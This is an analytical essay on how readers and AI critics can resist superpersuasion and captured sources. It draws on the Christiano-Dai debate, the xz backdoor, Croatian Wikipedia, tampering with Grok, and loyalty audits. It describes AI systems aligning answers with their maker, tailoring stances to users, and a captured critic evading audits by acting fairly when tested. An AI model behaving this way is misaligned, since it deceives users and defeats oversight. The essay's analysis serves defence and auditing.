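Christiano applied the model to a simplified version of Dai's attack. At each turn of a conversation, the attacker's AI samples a few plausible human replies and sends the one that will most increase the reader's confidence in the conclusion. No single reply looks wrong, since an honest speaker could have written any of them. Christiano assumes that natural replies would lead the reader to a conclusion she'd endorse, but that always picking the reply that most favours the attacker's conclusion makes her errors add up.

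The reader's AI can also predict how hard each reply will push her. One strong push could be manipulation or chance, but the AI can count strong pushes over many replies. Suppose the attacker drafts four replies each time and sends the strongest. About 68% of the attacker's replies (1 − 0.75⁴) will fall in the strongest quarter of what people might say at that point, compared with about 25% of an honest speaker's. If the AI starts with a 1% probability that the speaker is manipulating her, one such reply raises it to only about 3%. Ten replies, seven of them in the strongest quarter, should raise it to about 46%, and twenty replies in the same proportion should raise it to nearly 99%.

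An attacker can manipulate more by going slowly. If he selects only one reply in ten and writes the rest naturally, he can send about 86 times as many replies as an attacker who selects every one before giving the AI the same amount of evidence against him. That lets him send more than eight times as many selected replies. Halving the rate of manipulation roughly doubles the total he can do before giving the AI that much evidence. A long reflection would give him the time, but the effects of persuasion usually fade over months, so a very slow campaign might lose influence as fast as it gained it.

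The count also requires information about the source. The AI must know that all twenty replies came from the same person, and an attacker can hide this by spreading them over twenty accounts unless something like personhood credentials stops him. The AI must also know what an honest speaker would have said. A sincere vegetarian argues for vegetarianism at every turn, so well over a quarter of her replies will push hard in that direction. To distinguish her from a manipulator, the AI needs Dai's model of an uncompromised speaker, which is an idea of how she would talk if nobody had tampered with her.

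Christiano conceded that the two proposals converge in this case, calling his own "basically what you proposed". He thought his would still differ in letting the defender act on the specific reason the selected replies are misleading, without labeling the speaker as corrupted. That would spare honest people with unusual ideas. But this helps only when the AI can find such a reason, and Dai had chosen a case where it can't.

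He also pointed out that only the attacker knows which drafts it threw away. The defender can tell which of two replies pushes harder, but not whether a very persuasive reply was selected for its persuasiveness or is persuasive because good reasons support it.

Natural conversation may not be a sound baseline. Dai argued in a later comment that morality is in large part a status game, in which people adopt moral positions partly to look good. Few will admit this, since doing so would lower their status. If Dai is right, even honest speakers' replies are biased toward what sounds admirable, and an AI that compares everyone with them will treat that bias as normal.

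### Where parity runs out

Parity requires more than equal intelligence, because a defender as intelligent as the attacker may still lack information the attacker has, such as what he learned by trying the argument on thousands of other readers. Christiano set aside the case of a weaker defender, and said that without parity the other protections, such as liability, would matter again.

Complete parity would also make conversation nearly useless, because the theorem applies to honest friends as well as attackers. If the reader's AI already knows everything her friend knows, he has nothing to teach it and can't predictably change its estimate. Other people can improve the estimate only when they know something the AI doesn't, and in those cases the guarantee no longer holds.

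Christiano's last point in the exchange was a version of this. He thought the problem of unseen drafts could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the reader and her AI do not. He allowed one exception, which is that she might want the AI to defer to a process involving other people in case its own values or judgement are wrong. He presented the condition as narrow, but both cases seem common in a long reflection. Christiano himself later wrote, in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), that people need to talk because others have experiences and knowledge that they lack. MacAskill's proposal largely fits the exception, since it has people rather than AI systems settle what is right.

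How much protection the reader has probably depends on the kind of argument. If the argument is about whether a small chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain smaller one, nearly everything relevant is in the argument itself, so her AI could write its own range of plausible versions and check whether the one she received was suspiciously persuasive. But if a hospice nurse says thirty years of work have taught her that dying patients rarely want what their families think they want, the AI can't generate the range of things she might honestly have reported, so it can't tell whether she chose her most affecting cases. The nurse's identity and record are then better evidence than any analysis of her words.

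A deeper difficulty is that ideal deliberation has not been defined, and without a definition the AI cannot learn how X′ differs from X. Christiano discussed this gap in 2019. He thought that what a person would say after some idealized process of reflection was a reasonable, though debatable, stand-in for what she really prefers. Any particular process could fail, for example if her reflective self turned out to be selfish and opposed to her present values. He still considered this the best available approach, because anyone with a better idea could build that idea into the process.

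Suppose a film shot in a slaughterhouse predictably raises viewers' concern for animals by 20 points. The film corrects a blind spot if ideal deliberators would watch it, but it distorts viewers' judgment if ideal deliberators would instead reason calmly from written descriptions. Two AI systems with the same data and equal skill could therefore agree about all the film's effects on its viewers but disagree about whether it manipulates them.

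Christiano added that ideal deliberation is probably collective. Messages from other people, possibly including the attacker, would then help determine X. The argument from iterated expectations relies on M leaving X unchanged, so anyone defining a collective ideal would have to specify whose messages count. Christiano believed that the basic connection between producing manipulation and recognising it would still hold but would be "fuzzier".

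### What each has said since

During the exchange, Christiano worried that people would not put off moral deliberation as he hoped, and would keep arguing online while telling their AI systems not to protect them. This worried him more than whether communities could regain trust in one another after the period of rapid change.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano proposes that AI systems should compete for money and power on people's behalf while the people safely work out what they want. Persuasion doesn't fit cleanly into either deliberation or competition. When two people reason together, each learns from the other but also has a motive to filter what they say and exploit the other's biases. Christiano doesn't think AI systems that faithfully try to do what their users want would solve this problem, and he isn't sure it has a clean answer.

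He raises the possibility that Alice and Bob deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. When they meet again, neither will know whether the other has become an adversary. They could share details of their histories, or each join a new community built for the purpose, with members whose origins others can trust. These remedies are much closer to a source-based defense than his filter was, because they depend on knowing how people came to hold their views. A commenter worried that small groups with high mutual trust could still deliberate but couldn't pass their insights on to a world that mistrusted them.

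Christiano also notes that communities that reason badly normally lose out to those with more accurate views, and that this would stop if separation shielded them from competition. In a later reply to Dai under the essay, he saw little empirical support for the idea that many communities would slide backwards permanently, but he thought the danger might be greater in a world where everyone is secure and comfortable. No society has yet lived that way, so history provides limited evidence about this risk.

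In *Wei Dai's Shortform* in 2025, Dai argued that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging from fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, he has come to think this could take at least several decades, so he favours a long pause in AI development. He also warned that people who build careers and reputations on proposed solutions will find it harder to admit that none may be ready in time.

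Under his own proposal, which he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism", AI systems would support and correct people's philosophical reasoning based on a true theory of what makes such reasoning good. That theory would define X well enough for an AI to tell a push toward X from a push away from it, which Christiano's model does not. The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since they differ mainly on whether an AI can protect people before anyone has the theory.

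People would still have to accept the theory. Someone who discussed the proposal with Dai expected that a reasonable fraction of people would reject any account of good reasoning that contradicted their existing beliefs, and would be moved only by persuasion that worked equally well for any conclusion. Dai found this quite plausible, but hoped that the theory's unwelcome implications might become clear only after a great deal of computation, so that people could adopt the theory before they knew about them. By April 2026, Dai was writing that the solution would have to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Persuasion could also produce that agreement, so people would need some evidence for the theory other than its popularity.

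Another person discussing the proposal with Dai suggested that there might be no good theory of philosophical reasoning. Dai accepted the possibility but thought it would be very strange, because it would leave no agreed way to judge arguments even in the philosophy of mathematics. He pointed out that many people claim morality is subjective, but almost nobody thinks that claim is itself subjective. He hoped that if long research found no theory, it would at least explain why and give some guidance on what to do about superpersuasion without one.

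## How trusted sources are captured, and what each defense then catches

Christiano's filter protects a reader only while it still serves her interests. A persuader who can't get a bad argument past a trusted adviser may find it easier to take over the adviser. People have done this with a news agency's account, a software project, an encyclopedia and an AI chatbot.

### Four captures and how people noticed them

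The quickest way to capture a source is to steal its identity. On April 23, 2013, hackers got into the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and, at 1:07 p.m., tweeted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by TechZone360 (2013), the Dow Jones index lost about 1% between 1:08 and 1:10 and had recovered by 1:13. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets.

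The lie failed quickly because the hackers controlled only one of AP's channels. The false report never appeared on AP's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013) points out, and AP could deny it from another account. The White House also said the president was fine.

A more patient attacker earns the trust himself. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) traces an attack on xz, a free file-compression program included in many versions of Linux. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement and went on contributing useful work. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, then began to get emails complaining that he was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. The senders' addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented the senders, as in a Sybil attack. By the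 end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that would let an attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in.

Andres Freund, another programmer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that logins were using too much computing power. In his tests they took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024) says in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he is not a security researcher. By then the infected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Checking signatures would not have helped, because the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, as Liguori (2024) observed in a reply to Freund. Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attack came from the person "legitimately authorized to publish" the software.

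A group can also take over an institution gradually. Each language edition of Wikipedia chooses its own administrators, and from about 2011 to 2020 a small far-right group of them controlled the Croatian edition. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how the group undid the edits of people who disagreed, then blocked or banned those people. One article concerned Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave Holocaust deniers' low estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians' figures.

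People noticed the problem early, but fixing it took more than a decade. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the Wikipedia community's newsletter, dates the first complaints from editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. The wider Wikipedia community banned the group's leader only in November 2020. The following year, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's report. The report found that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. It also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

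The Serbian Wikipedia is of similar size and age to the Croatian one and faced similar threats, but it largely escaped capture. After interviewing members of both communities, Kharazian and colleagues concluded that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it looked worth capturing, let few people into its administration in its early years, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. An explanation drawn from two cases may not hold elsewhere, but a group of sages guiding a long reflection could easily have all three features.

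People inside a company can alter its AI system without outsiders seeing them do it. On May 14, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) cites a user who had asked for a baseball player's statistics. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission at about 3:15 a.m., and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that this person bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed the same day because the answers were so out of place.

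xAI's deliberate changes were harder to see. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times. In July 2025, the instructions told Grok to be "politically incorrect" and not to trust mainstream media blindly. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, although they still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, was much more neutral. xAI also admitted that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with the company (Willison, 2025). xAI treated this as a fault and changed the instructions.

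The July changes may not count as capture, since Musk had owned Grok all along. But he had promoted it as politically neutral, and anyone who trusted it in the spring for that reason was getting different advice under the same name by summer.

Such changes can be subtle. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who were identical except for their politics. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to suit both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda points out that a score for average bias would have missed this difference. Even a complete halt in corrections can go unnoticed. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, revealed in August that Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia run by Grok's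 maker, xAI, had been ignoring readers' corrections for more than three months.

How much to trust a source depends on how long a capture lasts as well as how often one happens. Suppose a source stays honest for a hundred years on average before someone captures it. If people then need ten years to recover it, as they did with Croatian Wikipedia, it spends about 9% of the time captured. If they need five weeks, the figure is 0.1%. Known cases probably make discovery look faster than it is, because they exclude captures that nobody has noticed.

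### Choosing among honest results

A persuader may not need to control any source. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies answered the evidence that smoking causes cancer partly by promoting independent research that suited them. In 1954 they sent a pamphlet emphasising such research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. They also paid for studies and published only the favourable ones. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how well these methods could work.

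In the model, an old treatment succeeds half the time and a new one slightly more often, say 55%. Scientists don't know whether the new one is better or worse. Those who favour it try it on some patients each round and share the results with colleagues. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. He invents nothing, and every scientist is honest. Under many settings, the policy makers are almost certain that the new treatment is worse by the time the scientists agree that it is better.

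Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients per round. Each success multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. An average study has a surplus of one success. But in about 26% of studies the treatment succeeds fewer than five times, so the propagandist has about five such studies to share per round, with a combined surplus of about 16 failures. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists hears, on average, a surplus of ten successes from them and 16 failures from the propagandist, so she drifts toward the wrong answer. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to drift toward the right one.

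Bigger studies give the propagandist far fewer misleading results to publish. With 100 patients each, only about 13% of studies would favour the old treatment, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. A propagandist who pays for his own research therefore prefers tiny studies. If he can afford 1,000 patients, he can run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the new treatment fails. Adding scientists doesn't help policy makers who listen to a fixed number of them, and often makes things worse, because the propagandist then has more unlucky results to choose from. Even a well-meaning journalist who reports one study from each side every round will slow the policy makers' progress toward the truth.

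The policy makers in the model naively treat the propagandist's selection of studies as an ordinary sample. They may also count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that preventing this double counting weakened the propagandist but left the general pattern intact. A reader who knew what the propagandist was doing could ignore him, but he would rarely disclose his role.

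This method works well on moral questions. No study, however large, can stop honest people from reaching opposite conclusions about them, so a donor can always find sincere philosophers who already agree with him. He can pay for their fellowships, translations and conferences without asking them to change a word. A reader who checks the authors will find real people with good reputations, and one who checks their arguments may find them as good as any. Neither reader can see how many equally good arguments on the other side were never published.

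### When a reputation is worth spending

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel models a person who must decide whether to trust someone without knowing what that person wants. Sources can show that they are reliable only by what they do, so they build credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy has as much reason to do this as a friend, because people will then believe him when it matters. He may tell the truth for years, then lie once the gain from a single lie exceeds the value of his reputation.

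Suppose an adviser earns $10,000 a year because people trust him. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $200,000 today. If a lie were certain to end his career, it would be profitable only if he gained more than $200,000 from it. If readers had only a 5% chance of exposing it, any gain over $10,000 would be enough. A reputation thus works like the deposits Christiano proposed, and it protects readers just as little when nobody can show that a piece of moral advice was dishonest.

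Jia Tan's more than two years of useful work on xz fit this pattern, and they show why honesty about small things is weak evidence of honesty about large ones. The problem is worse in a long reflection, which is supposed to end in choices that nobody can undo. Just before such a choice, an adviser would gain the most from a lie and have the least use for a good reputation, because few later decisions would remain to influence. Advisers who are honest out of conviction would not lie even then, but until that moment a reader would see the same conduct from them as from advisers who would.

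### What a hundred accurate claims prove

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a source is captured. She checks 100 of its claims and finds no errors. If a captured source would make a detectable error in 1% of its checkable claims, it would get through 100 of them without one about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Assuming that an honest source never errs, Bayes' rule gives

P(captured | no errors) = 0.05 × 0.37 / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95) ≈ 1.9%

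If a captured source lies only where nobody can check, it passes every check, and the probability that it is captured stays at 5%. A reader who doesn't know which kind of captor she faces should settle on a probability somewhere in between.

| How a captured source behaves | After 100 accurate claims | After 1,000 accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| It errs on 1% of checkable claims | 1.9% | almost 0% |
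| It is equally likely to err on 1% or to lie only where nobody can check | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| It lies only where nobody can check | 5% | 5% |

The calculation also assumes that the source was already captured when it made the first of these claims. If the takeover happened just before the last ten, only those ten count as evidence against capture, and the reader would still put the chance of capture at 4.5%, even if the captor were careless. She learns little about who controls a source today from what it said under its previous owner, which is why a source with a long and distinguished record is such an attractive target.

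### What each defense catches

A reader who checks sources and one who checks content would notice different things in the five kinds of capture.

| Route | Checking the source | Checking the content |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Exposes the impostor, if the real owner can speak through another channel | Exposes the lie, if the claim is checkable |
| Trust earned for later abuse | Finds nothing before the betrayal | Finds the harm, if someone looks in the right place |
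| Slow takeover | Finds little in the reputation, more in who bans whom | Finds false facts, and finds slant by comparison with other sources |
| Altered AI system | Finds the change, if outsiders can see the instructions | Finds crude changes quickly and subtle ones slowly |
| Selective funding | Finds the donor, if someone discloses the payments | Finds nothing in any single study |

Authentication works best against a stolen identity. If AP had signed its reports with a key kept away from Twitter, the hackers could not have forged its signature. In the other cases the source was who it claimed to be and its reputation was partly deserved, but more detailed information about the source would still have helped. A reader of Croatian Wikipedia who looked at which editors the administrators were blocking could have become suspicious without knowing any history, and a reader who saw Grok's instructions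 would not have needed to ask it 41 questions.

Checking content works the same way whoever controls the source. In all four documented cases, people noticed the capture because something in the source's output was wrong. But somebody has to look in the right place, and a careful attacker chooses a place where nobody looks. Jia Tan put one part of the backdoor only in the packaged files that Linux distributors download, not in the public source code. The rest was in test files that already looked like meaningless data. Freund found the backdoor by investigating a side effect.

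These discoveries also relied on facts. There had been no explosions, logins were measurably slow, and historians had documented the killings at Jasenovac. Suppose the Croatian article had got every fact right and argued only that later generations should stop condemning the people who ran the camp. Comparing it with the English and German editions would have shown that they disagreed, but not which was right.

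### When the critic is captured

Most readers will use an AI critic to help them examine long arguments. If someone has captured the critic, a reader who believes she is checking an argument's content is actually trusting a source, and she may be more confident than if she had knowingly relied on someone's word.

Suppose an honest critic approves 80% of arguments for true claims and 20% of arguments for false ones. The reader thinks there is a 5% chance that someone who wants to spread a certain doctrine has captured the critic. A captured critic approves 95% of arguments for the doctrine, whether or not the doctrine is true. The reader initially gives the doctrine a 20% chance of being true, then shows the critic a series of independent arguments for it, and the critic approves them all.

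| Approvals in a row | Doctrine's probability if she is sure the critic is honest | Doctrine's probability if she allows for capture | Probability that the critic is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46% | 14% |
| 3 | 94% | 72% | 29% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 52% | 59% |

The suspicion that the critic is captured makes little difference after one argument, but after ten approvals it matters more than anything the critic has said. An honest critic would approve ten arguments for a false doctrine only about once in ten million times, so if the doctrine is false, the critic is almost certainly captured. Even if the doctrine is true, an honest critic would find fault with at least one of the ten arguments about 89% of the time, so ten straight approvals should make her uneasy. A captor who understood this would have the critic reject a few of the weaker arguments.

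One captured critic can also mislead all its users in the same direction. They may be reassured that they agree, although their agreement is no stronger evidence than agreement among the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

Someone who controls a source that the critic consults can influence its judgments without tampering with the critic itself. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures quoted in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026). A critic that checks an argument's facts in a slanted encyclopedia may honestly report that they are correct.

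### Trust lock-in

Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for a situation in which many people trust a tool that doesn't deserve it, and the tool keeps their trust by recommending itself. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that others have adopted. This is normally harmless, but it makes an early favourite hard to displace. Someone with an agenda could build a critic that seems neutral but gradually serves that agenda. Forethought thinks a less sinister version may be more likely, in which a mediocre tool becomes popular before better ones exist, and commercial incentives lead it to praise itself and criticise its rivals.

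A locked-in critic would be harder to expose than Croatian Wikipedia was. Its administrators could ban editors, but they had no power over foreign newspapers or other language editions. People would presumably ask a popular AI critic about almost everything, including whether a rival critic is any good and whether to trust a newspaper report that the popular critic has been captured. A captured critic could privately give each person a plausible reason to doubt the report.

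Forethought expects the danger to grow as AI systems take over research and development. Today, building a good tool for tracking misinformation requires editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of the work, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy. Forethought still favours building such tools early. It argues that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that if people who worry about lock-in hold back, that advantage will go to people who don't. It also suggests that organisations with good motives and little money could concentrate on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

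### Testing a critic for loyalty

Forethought hopes that open audits will prevent trust lock-in. Outsiders could examine how a tool works, measure how it behaves, and leave a public record to consult when people disagree about which tools to trust. Forethought's proposed audits include a flip test for loyalty, which measures whether a critic judges a position more favourably when its maker holds it.

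Such a test needs many arguments, but it is easy to run when an AI system is judging them. Suppose a critic approves 60% of arguments when they come from its own maker and 50% when the same arguments come from a rival. An auditor would need about 390 arguments under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. A panel of human ethicists might take months to judge that many, and its members would remember the first version of each argument when they saw the second.

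Koch and Posztos ran a similar test on Grokipedia. They compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether the writer supports conservatives or liberals. As politicians' voting records became more conservative, Grokipedia's apparent slant moved to the right about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's, so its biographies exaggerated the political differences in both directions. If Musk had been using the encyclopedia to help his allies, Republicans in races where his political fund had spent heavily should have been shifted further to the right than other Republicans. The shift was 0.172 on the researchers' scale for the 27 such Republicans and 0.156 for 31 others in similar races, a difference that could easily be chance. But with so few people, the test could rule out only favouritism larger than about half the shift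 that other Republicans received.

An AI system doesn't always favor its maker's products. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek to judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which has the same maker as Grokipedia. But their verdicts are not fully independent, because the developers trained these systems on much the same text, probably including a great deal of Wikipedia.

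Timoneda describes two tests that developers run on their own models. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants, and Anthropic asks its models to argue opposite positions in paired prompts. Both tests use one question at a time, so they can miss a system that adapts to what a user has revealed during a conversation. In Timoneda's longer conversations about abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. A critic used in a long reflection would know far more about its users than these systems did, since it might have advised them for years.

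Audits also have to cover the version people are using. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in the first half of July 2025, so an audit from the start of the month would have been out of date within a week. A captured critic might also give fair answers whenever the questions looked like an audit. The xz backdoor did something similar. It stayed inactive when Freund first ran the login program outside its normal setting, apparently to make analysis harder, and it checked for certain debugging tools before running. Forethought recommends varying the audit methods periodically, mainly so that developers can't train their systems to do well on one fixed test.

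Flip tests have a further limit when the captor's aim is to spread a moral doctrine. Suppose a company sells digital companions and would profit if people came to believe the companions have rights. It could buy a critic and train it to be slightly too generous to every argument for that belief, whoever made it, and the critic would still pass a flip test. An auditor who compared the critic's verdicts from before and after the purchase might find that they had become more favorable to digital minds. But legitimate learning about digital minds could have changed the verdicts in the same way. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to find out who ordered the change and why, or judge the arguments about digital minds for herself.

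## Rules that use both source and content

An auditor may have to look at both an AI critic's owners and its arguments to learn why its verdicts have changed. Email providers, courts and scientific journals face similar problems, and each combines checks on source and content differently. Researchers have measured how well some of these combinations work.

### Email

For decades, anyone could put any address in the "From" line of an email. Three standards now help a receiving server detect a false one. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key. DMARC connects both checks to the address the reader sees, as the Internet Society explains. It also lets the domain's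 owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest, so email providers also track senders' reputations. Google won't help bulk senders with delivery problems if users report more than 0.3% of their messages as spam. Content filters then check the message itself for things like suspicious links.

Requiring authentication greatly reduced unauthenticated mail to Gmail users. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that it fell by 75% after the company began to require some form of authentication. In February 2024, Google added stricter rules for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays Google's figures of a resulting 65% fall and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. If the 65% and the 265 billion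 cover the same mail, about 140 billion such messages still went to Gmail users.

Criminals adapted by stealing real accounts. A phishing message, which tricks people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, passes every authentication check if it comes from a colleague's own account. Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* reports that more than a third of the phishing incidents Talos observed involved messages from accounts that attackers had already taken over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* reports that attackers first got in through phishing in 40% of the incidents Talos handled in 2025, and in just over half of those from the second quarter of 2026. Victims call in investigators after an attack has succeeded, so these figures overstate how often phishing gets past the filters, but they do show that it still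 works.

A hijacked account is a captured source that benefits from the trust people place in colleagues. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* notes that employees and automatic filters examine internal messages less closely than external ones. One remedy is to compare an account's new messages with its old ones. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a detector that needs only an organisation's past emails and performs about ten times better than earlier methods. This resembles Dai's idea of modelling an uncompromised speaker, but email is an easier case because a colleague rarely has an honest reason to start sending everyone links to a fake login page, while an honest thinker often has a reason to change her mind.

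Honest senders lose some mail to these rules, though estimates of how much vary. DMARCPulse's *Why half of emails fail DMARC* reports that nearly 46% of 450 million emails analysed by the internet company Cloudflare failed the DMARC check, and argues that many of them were legitimate. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*, which also draws on Cloudflare, puts the pass rate at 89%. Even an 11% failure rate would affect many messages.

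### Expert evidence in court

American courts have moved in the opposite direction, from judging experts by their standing toward judging their methods. Under the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court admitted scientific evidence if the relevant field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method themselves, considering whether it can be tested, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, and what standards control its use. General acceptance remained one factor. The Manhattan Institute quotes the Court's instruction to focus on "principles and methodology" rather than the expert's conclusions.

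Judges like this role but seem poorly equipped for it. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a national survey of state judges, found that only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation, and 4% clearly understood error rates. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because juries had convicted the defendant in every case where he had testified.

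Experiments support this. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a 2019 study by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera, in which 111 judges read about an expert who had tested a litigant's intelligence. Some read about a reliable test that the psychologist gave without knowing what result to expect. Others read about an unreliable test, or one whose psychologist expected a particular result. These differences didn't affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. With about 37 judges for each version, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but an earlier study also found that Florida judges admitted flawed and sound research at the same rate. Cross-examination about the test's flaws also didn't help 192 mock jurors evaluate the evidence.

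The law professor Edward Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, concludes that courts should stop asking judges and jurors which expert is right, since courts call experts because judges and jurors don't know the subject. He thinks a few hours of teaching can't replace years of experience. A jury would decide whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. Judges may partly work this way already. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, studies of published opinions suggest that judges scrutinised experts more after *Daubert* but still relied mainly on general acceptance.

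When people rely on consensus, it matters who reports it. In December 2025, a reference manual that explains science to judges gained a chapter on climate change. Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges* describes how 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded its removal, calling it advocacy and objecting that its writers had not consulted dissenters. The Federal Judicial Center removed it within weeks. The National Academies, which had published the manual jointly, kept the chapter online until August, then took it down while they reviewed how it was produced. They said the review did not concern the validity of climate science. So people can change what judges believe about a scientific consensus without changing what scientists think.

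AI-generated evidence has led the courts to consider combining the two tests more explicitly. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft rule for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The output would have to meet the same standards of method as expert testimony. Ordinarily the party would also need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, because nobody can cross-examine a machine. The committee is still studying the draft.

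### Peer review without names

Journals can make reviewers judge content first by hiding the authors' names. The editor still knows who wrote the paper, so different people check the source and the content. But according to LSE (2023), reviewers in most disciplines usually still see the names.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how seeing authors' names affected reviewers at a computer science conference. Two reviewers of each paper saw the names and two did not. Those who saw them were more likely to recommend acceptance for papers by famous authors (1.63 times the odds), from top universities (1.58 times) and from top companies (2.10 times). They also asked to review fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions.

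Like Huber's experiment with a laureate's name, this one can't show which reviewers judged better. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, checked this by following 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference for five years. Reviewers who saw names scored students' papers about 0.25 standard deviations below other papers, and hiding the names cut this gap by more than 60%. Judged by later citations, the papers that reviewers would have accepted without names were about as good as those they would have accepted with names, and any difference in the average was smaller than five citations.

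Hiding names does little to reduce reviewers' inconsistency. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because ratings were noisy. The two sets of ratings predicted later publication about equally well.

Both experiments support screening off, since experts who read the content lost little by not knowing the author. But most scientists aren't trying to manipulate their reviewers. When the American Economic Association's journals stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2011, one reason it gave was that reviewers couldn't assess authors' conflicts of interest. Anonymity is also hard to keep. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40% to 50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with more than 100 published papers.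 Today's AI systems can presumably do better.

### Source for attention, content for belief

A reflecting community could check source first and content second, as email providers do. It would use records, credentials and deposits to choose which arguments get a careful reading. Readers would then judge those arguments without seeing the authors' names, as reviewers do at many conferences.

To get past both defenses, an attacker must earn a good record, steal an identity or recruit someone respectable, and must also convince readers who don't know about the respectable name. But anonymous reading hides the information readers need to allow for selection, so someone else who knows the source should adjust their verdict afterwards.

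Honest outsiders lose the chance to be read, and fairness later in the process can't restore it. The community could reserve some places for unknown authors and fill them by lot, but a lottery favors whoever submits the most entries. If 500 honest outsiders compete for ten places and an attacker adds 4,500 essays written by AI, the attacker will win about nine. Personhood credentials would limit each person to one entry, so the attacker would need to bribe thousands of people to do the same.

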